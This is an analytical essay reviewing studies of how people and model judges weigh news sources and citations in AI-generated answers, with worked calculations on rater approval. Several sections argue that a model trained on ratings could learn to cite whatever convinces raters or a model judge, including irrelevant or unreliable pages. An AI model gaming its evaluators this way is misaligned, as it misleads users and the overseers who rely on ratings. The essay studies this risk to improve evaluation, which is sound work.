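Raters usually see an outlet's name along with its text. To measure the name's effect, researchers show the same text with different names or none. In *Partisan motivated reasoning and misinformation in the media*, partisans read a true or false news excerpt attributed to CNN, Fox News or no source. Regardless of their politics, they didn't blindly judge the excerpt by its source.

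In *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) showed 562 Americans 24 political headlines formatted as Facebook posts, half of them true. Some people saw no publisher, some saw its web address in small gray text, and some saw a large logo. Neither the address nor the logo made people better at telling true headlines from false ones. A second experiment with 1,845 people compared the gray text with the logo and again found no difference. The logo also made no difference for a true Fox News headline, though Trump supporters strongly trusted Fox News and Clinton supporters strongly distrusted it. That was only one headline, so it is weak evidence about partisan outlets in general.

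People seem to learn little from a news site's name that they can't already tell from the headline. Dias and colleagues asked some people how much they trusted 60 news sites and asked others how accurate 600 headlines from those sites seemed, without naming the sites. Headlines from trusted sites tended to seem more accurate (r = 0.53 in one sample and 0.43 in another). In a final experiment with 2,007 people, the name mattered only when trust in the site didn't match the plausibility of the headline. It made plausible headlines from distrusted sites less believable and implausible headlines from trusted sites more believable.

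Lower belief in plausible headlines from distrusted sites was often a mistake. The researchers fact-checked 120 of these headlines and found that 65 were entirely true and 34 contained some falsehood. They couldn't settle the other 21. They concluded that emphasizing the publisher could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

That conclusion goes a little too far. About a third of the headlines they could settle contained a falsehood, which is a lot for a source that a model cites as evidence. If plausible headlines from mainstream sites are wrong much less often, the source's name still helps someone choose between the two. Testing this would require fact-checking mainstream headlines in the same way. Results from other studies are also mixed. Dias and colleagues list six in which the source affected how believable news seemed and three in which it didn't.

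A rater who knows the subject should therefore usually gain little from an outlet's name. When a plausible claim comes from a distrusted outlet, it is better to check the claim itself. Going by these headlines, a rater who relied on the name would doubt about twice as many true claims as false ones.

### Labels from a ratings firm

A developer could replace raters' opinions of outlets with a professional label. NewsGuard, whose journalists score news sites, sells a browser extension that puts a colored shield next to links in search results and social media feeds. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested the extension in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions*. They surveyed 3,337 Americans, encouraged a random subset to install it, and tracked the browsing of 968 participants.

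After three weeks, the labels had no detectable average effect on how much people read from low-quality sites. They also didn't reduce belief in popular falsehoods about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, and the sample was large enough to rule out even small effects. There was only suggestive evidence that the people who read the most misinformation switched to better sources.

The trial measured what people chose to read and what they believed weeks later. A rater has to give a verdict on the source in front of them, so a label might well influence raters more than it influenced the trial's participants. Whether it would improve their verdicts depends on the label's accuracy.

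### Disputes over who rates the raters

NewsGuard's critics say it favors the left. In late 2024, Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, called for an investigation and said the company seemed to give "a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. In a petition to the agency, NewsGuard (2026) replied that many of those outlets score lower than comparable ones on the right, and that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC.

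The FTC demanded records from NewsGuard in May 2025, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025). That September, the agency allowed the advertising companies Omnicom and IPG to merge, with conditions. FIRE, the free speech group that represents NewsGuard, says one condition bars the merged company from using news ratings to decide where to buy ads. In its lawsuit, NewsGuard alleges that the FTC added this condition at the urging of Newsmax, a conservative outlet unhappy with its low score. The FTC denies that its demand for records was retaliation.

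NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026. MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* reports that the FTC later dropped its demand after three more advertising groups accepted similar terms, which bar them from considering a media company's "political or ideological viewpoints" when buying ads unless a client tells them to. The judge denied an injunction against the FTC because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm, its attorney told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. NewsGuard asked an appeals court in June to reverse that decision, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* describes the judges questioning its lawyer about the harm. Media Matters, a progressive watchdog that the FTC also investigated, won an injunction in August 2025 and kept it on appeal.

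These rulings don't establish whether NewsGuard's scores are accurate. The cases are about what the government may do to a company that publishes opinions, and NewsGuard itself notes in its petition that the Constitution would protect even biased ratings. Comparing Fox News with MSNBC doesn't settle the question either, because two outlets are too few to show how the company treats hundreds of others. Properly testing the scores would require fact-checking a fair sample of stories from each outlet, as it would for Wikipedia's list of sources.

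Lin and colleagues, who published the domain quality scores that other researchers use, found in 2023 that several sets of expert ratings largely agreed. This makes it unlikely that NewsGuard's scores reflect only one company's judgment. But the experts could share a political outlook, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that the ratings are accurate, for the reason Goldman gives.

### What a politically mixed panel can correct

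Developers can also recruit raters from across the political spectrum and give each side equal weight, as Pennycook and Rand did when they averaged ordinary people's ratings of news sites. If a source deserves 3 out of 5, and Democrats give it 4 while Republicans give it 2, the average is right. This works whether the two sides disagree because of motivated reasoning or just because they have different starting beliefs, so the developer doesn't need to know which.

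Averaging the ratings of equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans cancels their errors only if those errors are opposite and equal. If a source deserves a 3, and Democrats give it 4 while Republicans give it 3, the average is 3.5, which is less accurate than the Republicans' rating alone. If both groups give it 2 because they have never heard of it, the average is still 2. American Democrats and Republicans could also share a distrust of foreign newspapers, which balancing the panel by party would not remove.

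A balanced panel won't necessarily give both sides' sources the same marks, and it shouldn't if one side's sources are less accurate. The social network X attaches a correction to a post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate the correction as helpful. Even so, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) found that X's users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Bias among the people rating the corrections probably doesn't explain this difference, because both sides had to approve. But volunteers choose which posts to write corrections for, so the posts that reach a vote may not be a fair sample.

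Political balance is harder to achieve when only one or two people rate each answer. A developer can still assign raters at random from a mixed pool, so that opposite biases roughly cancel over the thousands of comparisons used to train the reward model. The biases may not cancel if raters choose their own tasks, because people who volunteer to rate answers about gun laws probably have strong views on guns. Averaging also hides the difference between a source that everyone finds mediocre and one that half the panel trusts completely and the other half not at all. Keeping each side's ratings separate would let the developer send divisive sources to someone who can check their claims.

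## What citations do to trust in AI answers

A citation may influence raters even if they never find out where it leads, because the number after a sentence implies that the claim has evidence behind it. Trust in an answer could therefore depend on whether it has citations, whether people check them, and how credible the cited sources are. Researchers know most about the first of these and least about the last.

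### Answers with and without citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some people got relevant links, taken from the top Google results for the answer's text. Others got random links from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about cooking.

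The average trust rating was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five wasn't significant. After adjusting for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, or about a sixth of a standard deviation.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their evidence is weak. Trust in answers with random citations was 0.27 points lower than in answers with relevant ones, and only 0.13 points higher than in answers with none. The paper doesn't report a test of whether that 0.13-point gain differs from zero.

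The 0.27-point gap is hard to explain. Participants saw only a number such as [1] and had to hover over it to see the web address, which they did for 9.8% of the answers with citations. Ratings of those answers would have had to fall by nearly three points to lower the average by 0.27. But people gave an average of 7.55 to answers whose random citations they had checked, only about 0.6 below the averages for answers with citations. Much of the gap may therefore be chance. The comparison is between 87 people and 110 others, and the analysis treats each person's roughly ten ratings as independent.

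Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger test with 4,927 US adults. They showed people Google's AI-written answers to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. One group saw the answers with clickable references and another saw the same text without them. The group that saw references trusted the answers more and was more willing to share them with a friend. The result held when the researchers randomly reshuffled the group assignments to check how often chance would produce it. But when they analyzed each question separately, references significantly raised trust on only three: jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of police, and policies against inflation.

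Li and Aral also varied whether the references were valid, and this made no difference to trust. But the test was fairly mild. In seven of the nine answers, they replaced a single reference with a broken, invalid or made-up one. The other two answers already had made-up references, so they were the same in both versions. People might react differently to an answer in which every link is bad.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots that cited sources more often were not consistently more accurate. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of responses, but ranked third for accuracy, at 93.7%. GPT-5 cited sources second most often, in 97.8% of responses, but ranked fifth for accuracy, at 85.0%. These figures compare different models, so a citation could still be a reason to trust one of a model's answers more than another.

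### What happens when people check

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Participants chose when to check, and someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look at its sources, so this doesn't show that checking lowers trust. Ding and colleagues expected this pattern because they think of trust as a willingness not to monitor someone. The experiment also counted a citation as checked whenever the mouse passed over its number, which may sometimes have happened by accident. Of the 101 people who saw five numbers, 59 hovered over at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw a single number.

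People who checked random citations didn't trust the chatbot less on later questions. The web addresses alone may not have shown them that the links were irrelevant.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people adopted an AI's answer. The study gave 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Most people in a pilot study had got these questions wrong. Participants saw responses from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some responses included an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. Participants could open the sources but had agreed not to search the web.

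The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's response | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Correct, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Wrong, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Sources made people more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept both. Most real chatbot answers include an explanation, so a wrong answer with an explanation is the most realistic case. When a wrong answer had both an explanation and sources, 76.9% of people accepted it, almost as many as when it had neither.

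When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open any. Participants again chose whether to click, so those who did may also have been more careful in other ways.

### How trust can rise while reliance falls

Ding and colleagues found that citations raised trust, and Kim and colleagues found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Both effects appear in Kim and colleagues' data. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised people's rating of how well it justified the answer from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, but fewer people adopted the answer. Someone can give a response credit for citing sources, then read the sources and decide that the response is wrong.

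The tasks also gave people different reasons to check the links. Ding's participants rated answers to their own questions and never had to act on them. Kim's participants had to give an answer that could be right or wrong, and could check it only through the links. Money probably doesn't explain the difference, because both teams report paying a fixed amount with no bonus for accuracy.

The two studies also used different kinds of sources. Kim and colleagues found that the sources in their study were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so people could use them to spot a wrong answer. The links in Ding's experiment were random, so people couldn't use them to check the answers. If Theta had cited pages that repeated its mistakes, opening them would probably have made people more confident in the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues' results therefore show that good sources can help people who are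 able to open them, not that citations help in general.

### How the sources are displayed

Developers can make sources easier to see or open. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) asked 372 people to write a short essay on a policy question with the help of an AI system that cited web pages. The study compared four ways to display the sources: a list that stayed hidden until people opened it, a card that popped up when they hovered over a citation, a list at the end of each response, and a sidebar that lined up each source with the text citing it.

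How often people hovered over source cards varied with the display, from an average of 33 times with the sidebar and 26 with the list at the end to about 6 with the pop-up cards and 5 with the hidden list. Some of this difference is to be expected, since a mouse is more likely to cross a card that is always on the screen. People with the hidden list spent the most time reading sources, at 69 seconds on average, and people with pop-up cards spent the least, at 23 seconds.

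None of this had a significant effect on trust. Every group's essays also had about the same number of citations, perhaps because He and Liu required at least four. An AI grader scored the sidebar group's essays higher for critical thinking when the AI's responses had more citations, but the sidebar seemed to do worse when there were few. The researchers tested many combinations of displays and scores, so this finding needs to be replicated.

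In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), crowd workers chose which of two responses they trusted more, then chose again after seeing an explanation of each. Depending on the question, the explanation listed supporting passages, linked each statement to a passage, or indicated whether the response had missed important points. Workers picked the better response in 84 of 300 comparisons before seeing explanations and in 165 afterward. Linking statements to passages moved 27 choices from the worse response to the better one, compared with 23 for listing passages and 19 for noting missing points.

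This is a big improvement, but the explanations made the task much easier. The worse response often came with a statement that it had "no traceable origin", which real systems rarely provide. The study also had only 21 participants, six of whom made 180 of the 300 comparisons. Some workers said they didn't care about sources when the question was a matter of opinion.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes two experiments with citations that show the data analysis behind a claim when people hover over them. These citations could make people's judgments more sensitive to whether the evidence supported the claim. Showing people the evidence may help more than linking to it.

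### How often people open cited links

People don't open most cited links. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants opened at least one source for 26% of the responses that cited sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on each of the several chatbots it compared. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. People were mostly satisfied with the answers, including those from systems with less accurate references.

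These were experiments, and people may check even less in everyday life. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked the browsing of a panel of Google users and found that they very rarely clicked the sources in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above some search results. The researchers counted only the first three links in each summary, so they missed some clicks. Users also clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

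Experts opened more sources, but still fewer than in an ordinary search. In *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025), 21 people with technical expertise asked questions in Google and in one of three AI search tools: Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat. They hovered over about two sources and clicked on one in the AI tools, whereas in Google they hovered over 12 and clicked on four. The AI tools displayed only about four sources per answer, so there were fewer to click on.

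The experts checked more sources when a question went against their own views, such as when a zoo supporter asked why zoos shouldn't exist. They clicked on an average of 1.72 sources in these cases, compared with 0.48 when the question matched their views.

The number of links to check varies widely. *Sources of Truth* (2026) counted the citations in AI answers to mental health questions. Half of ChatGPT's English answers had about a dozen or fewer, but a few had far more, which raised the average to 32. Answers to questions about medication had the most, averaging 44 across ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews.

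### What the links lead to

People can't safely skip checking the citations in AI answers, because AI systems sometimes cite unreliable sources or sources that don't support their claims. Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that AI search engines often gave inaccurate citations and made statements their sources didn't support. The 21 experts in Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' study reported similar problems. All of them found citations that didn't support the text, and 12 noticed that apparently different sources had the same content. Twelve distrusted some types of cited source, such as a LinkedIn post in answer to a scientific question. These numbers are counts of the experts who noticed each problem, not of how often it occurred.

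Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, measured how often AI systems cited bad sources. They took 100 claims that fact checkers had investigated, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues, and put each one to four assistants in six ways, three of them worded as if the user believed the claim. They rated the cited sites using Media Bias/Fact Check's published ratings, adding their own categories for sites such as government pages and social media. An AI model judged whether the cited pages supported the statements in each answer.

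| Assistant | Sources per answer | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Answers citing a disinformation site | Claims supported by a cited source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% | 85% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% | 74% |

Non-credible sources were rare, but GPT-5 cited so many sources that 15% of its answers still included a disinformation site. When Qwen Chat cited a non-credible source, about 60% of the factual claims in that answer relied on such sources. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets.

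GPT-5 did better in the 58 conversations where it switched to its slower "thinking" mode, with 85.8% credible sources and 0.4% non-credible ones. The system switched automatically, so the questions in those conversations may also have differed from the others.

These results probably make the assistants look better than they would on most subjects. Fact checkers had already investigated every claim, and fact-checking sites accounted for between 16% and 35% of each assistant's citations. Vykopal and colleagues also excluded unrated sites from the credibility percentages, which leaves out most niche sources. The assistants may do worse when good sources are scarcer, as with local claims. Credible sources supported only 53% to 67% of what the assistants said about local claims, compared with 81% to 87% on health.

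The assistants in this audit date from late 2025, and citation patterns can vary greatly by product and question. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) collected answers to 651 queries between June and September 2026. Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers. Gemini cited an average of 10 pages per answer, and 13% of its citations were to Reddit.

### A missing experiment

No published experiment seems to change only the credibility of the cited sources while keeping the AI's answer the same. Ding and colleagues varied whether the links were relevant, and Li and Aral varied whether one of the links was valid. Łajewska and Balog compared better and worse responses, but both the text and the sources differed. In 1951, Hovland and Weiss kept the text the same and changed the named source, but they used whole articles and famous sources.

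In a simple experiment, everyone would see the same answer saying that cooked rice keeps for ten days. One group's links would go to a national food safety agency, another's would go to the Home Food Safety Institute, and a third group would see no links. The linked pages would have to say the same thing so that only the publisher differed. If both groups with links trusted the answer equally, and more than the group without, people would be giving credit for the citation and ignoring the source. The researchers should also test a correct answer to find out whether people who distrust the Institute reject true claims along with false ones.

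## Does the evidence about readers apply to raters of AI answers?

Most of the studies so far observed students, survey participants or ordinary web users. They matter to a developer who employs raters because of an argument with four steps:

1. Raters judge an unfamiliar source mostly by what the page and the answer show.
2. Those features are poor guides to the source's reliability.
3. Time limits and instructions discourage raters from checking elsewhere.
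4. A model trained on ratings learns to cite whatever raters find convincing.

If the first three steps hold, a rater's approval of an unfamiliar source is weak evidence that the source is reliable. If the fourth also holds, that evidence gets weaker as training continues. There are good objections to some of the steps, and few studies have looked at people who rate AI answers.

### How much an approval is worth

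Suppose a model cites 1,000 unfamiliar sources, 90% of them reliable, and raters accept 90% of the reliable sources and 60% of the unreliable ones. These rates are invented, because nobody seems to have measured them for raters.

| | Reliable | Unreliable | Unreliable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cited sources | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Accepted | 810 | 60 | 6.9% |
| Rejected | 90 | 40 | 30.8% |

The raters' approval lowers the unreliable share only from 10% to 6.9%. Raters are 1.5 times as likely to approve a reliable source as an unreliable one (0.9 ÷ 0.6), so approval multiplies the odds that a source is reliable by 1.5. Rejection is more informative, since raters are four times as likely to reject an unreliable source as a reliable one. But 90 of the 130 rejected sources are reliable, so training the model to avoid all 130 would remove more reliable sources than unreliable ones.

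The result depends heavily on how often raters accept unreliable sources. If they accepted only 20% of them, the unreliable share of accepted sources would fall to 2.4%. The result also depends on the starting mix. If half of the 1,000 sources were unreliable and raters accepted sources at the original rates, 40% of the accepted sources would be unreliable.

### When the model can choose which page to cite

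A model that searches the web can often choose which of several pages to cite for the same claim. Suppose it finds five unreliable pages, and raters would accept each with a probability of 60%, independently of the others. The chance that they would reject all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, a model that had learned to predict raters' verdicts perfectly would cite a page they would accept.

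This can make approval useless as a sign of reliability. If 900 of 1,000 questions had one reliable page each and the other 100 had only five unreliable pages each, raters would accept 810 reliable sources and 99 unreliable ones. Unreliable sources would make up 10.9% of those accepted, slightly more than the 10% that would result from citing one page per question without any rating.

The 99% figure is a worst case. If all five pages used the same template, raters might accept all or none of them, and the chance that at least one passed would be only 60%. Real reward models also predict raters' verdicts imperfectly, so the model would sometimes pick a page that raters reject. If the search also found a reliable page, the model would often cite that instead, because raters accept reliable pages more often, so the danger is greatest on subjects with few good pages. Stricter raters would not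 solve the problem, because even if they accepted each unreliable page only 20% of the time, at least one of the five would pass in 67% of cases.

### Are trained and paid raters different?

Developers can screen, train and pay their raters, which might make them much better judges than students. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) studied paid raters of answers written from retrieved web passages (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). They recruited 420 people through the research platform Prolific who had each completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 99%.

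Each questionnaire had 15 pairs of answers and took 25 minutes on average. Raters therefore spent an average of 100 seconds per pair reading two answers of about 250 words each and answering seven questions about qualities such as coherence and depth. Gienapp and colleagues left out factual correctness and consistency with the sources because judging them would have required comparing each answer with its sources in depth. The raters had no instruction to check sources and hardly any time to do so.

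They also agreed little with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.19. It rose to 0.41 when the researchers removed the judgments of roughly the least competent quarter of raters. Their software estimated competence from the judgments themselves, without known right answers, so some of the increase came from the way raters were selected.

Training doesn't guarantee careful reading either. At the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual test of search systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology trained human judges to decide whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supported a sentence in an AI answer. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared their verdicts with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The verdicts matched on 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage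 pairs. Another person then independently judged a sample of the disagreements, and matched GPT-4o 51% of the time and the trained judge 31%.

Some of the human judges missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others seem to have relied on what they already knew about the subject. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as giving partial credit to a passage that was merely on the same theme.

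Thakur and colleagues treated the cited passages as "ground truth", so TREC's results don't measure how well anyone judges credibility. But judging whether a passage supports a claim should be easier than judging whether its source is credible, because everything the judge needs is on the screen.

Some instructions do encourage outside checks. Google's are the clearest exception, since they require search raters to research a site's reputation. An AI developer can do the same if it is willing to pay for the extra time. The studies of readers suggest that this would help somewhat. Training improved people's searching more than their verdicts, and a bonus for accuracy raised the share of correct verdicts by several percentage points.

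### Do more raters cancel the errors?

A developer can go by the majority verdict of several raters. Like an average rating, this cancels random mistakes but not shared ones.

In the worked case, suppose five raters judge each of the 1,000 sources independently. A majority would accept 99% of the reliable sources, up from 90% with one rater. It would also accept 68% of the unreliable ones, up from 60%, because each rater is more likely than not to accept an unreliable source. Unreliable sources would make up 7.1% of those accepted, slightly more than with one rater. A majority vote would reduce false acceptances only if each rater accepted unreliable sources less than half the time.

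If the developer required all five raters to approve a source, the unreliable share would fall to 1.4%, but the panel would reject 41% of the reliable sources. Even this gain depends on the raters making mistakes independently. If they all trust the same polished but unreliable pages and distrust the same plain but reliable ones, five raters will return the same verdicts as one, and the share will stay at 6.9%, even on a politically balanced panel.

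Some evidence suggests that different judges struggle with the same material. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), three doctoral students, 165 crowd workers and 13 language models classified political texts from 14 published studies. The texts that divided the students also tended to divide the crowd workers and the models. Nakamura and colleagues think the main cause was ambiguity in the texts and the coding rules, and agreement improved when they clarified a vague rule.

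Classifying a political speech is a different task from judging a source, but the result is a reason not to assume that raters' errors are independent. Developers can use disagreement among raters to find hard cases, but this won't reveal a page that fools every rater.

### If most cited sources are sound

All this might hardly matter if AI systems mostly cite good sources. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) examined 366,087 citations that 12 AI search models made in spring 2025. Of the citations to news sources with a quality rating, 96.2% of OpenAI's were to high-quality outlets, compared with 92.2% of Google's and 89.7% of Perplexity's.

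News sites accounted for only 9% of the citations, though, and about a fifth of those had no rating. So the figures cover about 7% of all citations and probably leave out most niche sources.

Even if most cited sources are sound, that doesn't make a rater's approval informative. If 95% of the sources in the worked case are reliable, then 96.6% of the accepted ones are, but the developer could have been 95% confident in each source without hiring anyone. Still, the total number of bad citations may be small, at least on subjects with plenty of good sources.

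### What people reward when they vote

Search Arena is a public website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed AI search systems and vote for the better one. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyzed 12,652 of these votes and found that people tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations.

For about 800 conversations, the team used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Supporting and irrelevant citations were both associated with winning, with coefficients of 0.285 and 0.273 respectively. If two answers are otherwise equal but one has a standard deviation more claims with supporting citations, that answer's predicted chance of winning is about 57%, and the same is true for irrelevant citations.

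Voters also slightly favored answers that cited technology sites, community platforms and social media, and slightly disfavored those that cited Wikipedia. After reading some of the losing answers, Miroyan and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too out of date for news. If so, the voters were judging usefulness rather than credibility.

Yang used votes from the same site to test directly whether the quality of cited news outlets was related to which answer voters preferred. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the voter chose a winner, outlet quality had no significant association with the vote. This is limited evidence that voters are indifferent to outlet quality, because nearly all the rated outlets were good and voters had few chances to vote against an answer that cited a bad one.

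These voters may have judged answers differently than raters would, because they asked their own questions and nobody told them to look at the sources. The results are also only correlations, so answers with more citations may have won partly for other reasons.

None of this shows directly what a model would learn from the votes. To find out, researchers would need to train one model on ordinary ratings and another on ratings by people who had investigated every source, then compare the pages the two models cite. Without such an experiment, the argument's last step rests on how reward models work. A reward model fitted to these votes could easily learn to give irrelevant citations nearly as much credit as supporting ones. Whether the answering model then cites more irrelevant pages depends on what else the developer rewards, and a separate check on source quality could counteract the effect.

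### Testers who noticed content farms

The best evidence that people can catch bad sourcing comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering post from June 2025. In this system, a lead agent divides a question among several other agents, which search the web at the same time. A language model scored their output on five criteria, including source quality, which meant whether the agents had used primary sources rather than weaker secondary ones.

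Human testers noticed that Anthropic's early agents consistently chose content farms over more authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Content farms are sites that mass-produce pages designed to rank highly in search engines. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the agents' prompts, which it says helped resolve the problem.

The testers evidently didn't go by appearance alone, since they saw value in personal blogs. They may also have had an advantage over a rater who sees only one pair of answers. A single content farm page can look fine, but someone who tries the same system many times can see that it keeps choosing such pages. Developers could give raters the same advantage by occasionally showing them all the sources that a model cited in a hundred answers.

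Anthropic gives no figures for how often the testers were right or how much the new prompts helped. It also doesn't say whether the model judge was already scoring source quality when the testers spotted the problem, so we can't conclude that people beat the judge at the same task. Still, the case shows that a system can favor bad sources for reasons other than raters' taste. The agents probably chose the content farms because those sites ranked above the better sources in search results.

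### Can models judge the sources instead?

A language model could look up the publisher behind every citation in a long answer, which would take a person most of an hour. It would also have to weigh the findings correctly, and models have differed greatly in what influences their judgments.

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested models that are now obsolete, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. They collected web pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. Each model read two conflicting paragraphs and answered yes or no, and the researchers counted how often its answer agreed with each paragraph.

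Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references, which might impress a person, or making the tone more neutral had no effect or made a paragraph slightly less convincing to the models. Adding a sentence at the top that said which question the text was about made it win substantially more often. The researchers had removed the web addresses and publication dates, so the experiment couldn't test whether who had written a page affected the models' choices.

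Schuster, Gautam and Markert did vary the source in *Whose Facts Win?* (January 2026). They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, attributing each fact to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private individual. Overall, the models favored government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference.

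Official bodies often know more than strangers on social media, so the order is a reasonable starting point. But the agencies existed only as names, which are easy to fake. A judge that followed this pattern might well prefer the Home Food Safety Institute's figure of ten days for cooked rice to the retired microbiologist's four, especially if a newspaper had repeated the Institute's figure.

Newer models can do better when told how accurate each source has been. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed and one had the better track record. They then swapped the track records and measured how far the models' choices moved toward the source that now had the better record. In a separate test, they varied whether the reports rested on independent evidence. The table shows the effects for five of the models, in percentage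 points.

| Model | Identified the source with the better record | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All five models could almost always tell which source had the better record, but Qwen3.8-27B's choices didn't change when the records did. GPT-6 Sol always followed the better record and almost ignored independence, perhaps because the record was enough to decide its choice. A developer therefore can't learn how a model will judge sources just by asking it which one is more reliable. Instructions can help, since adding an explicit rule for weighing evidence raised the effect of track records by 39 and 47 points in two Qwen models.

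Zhang and colleagues supplied the track records in the prompt. For a niche source, a model judge would have to find the track record itself, and often none exists. A model trained against such a judge could also learn to cite whatever convinces the judge, just as it could with human raters. People and models share some shortcuts. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites research in which both trusted the same text more when it was labeled as written by a person.

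Combining human and model judges works only if the people judge independently. In the TREC study, human judges who saw GPT-4o's verdict first matched it 72% of the time, compared with 56% for those who didn't see it. The two conditions covered different questions, so seeing the verdict may not explain the whole gap. Judges who saw the verdict still found no support in about 13% of the pairs that GPT-4o had rated as fully supported, the same share as judges who hadn't seen it. But *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites several experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first were more likely to agree with it, even when it was clearly wrong. A developer who wants a second opinion on a source should therefore record the rater's verdict before revealing the model's.
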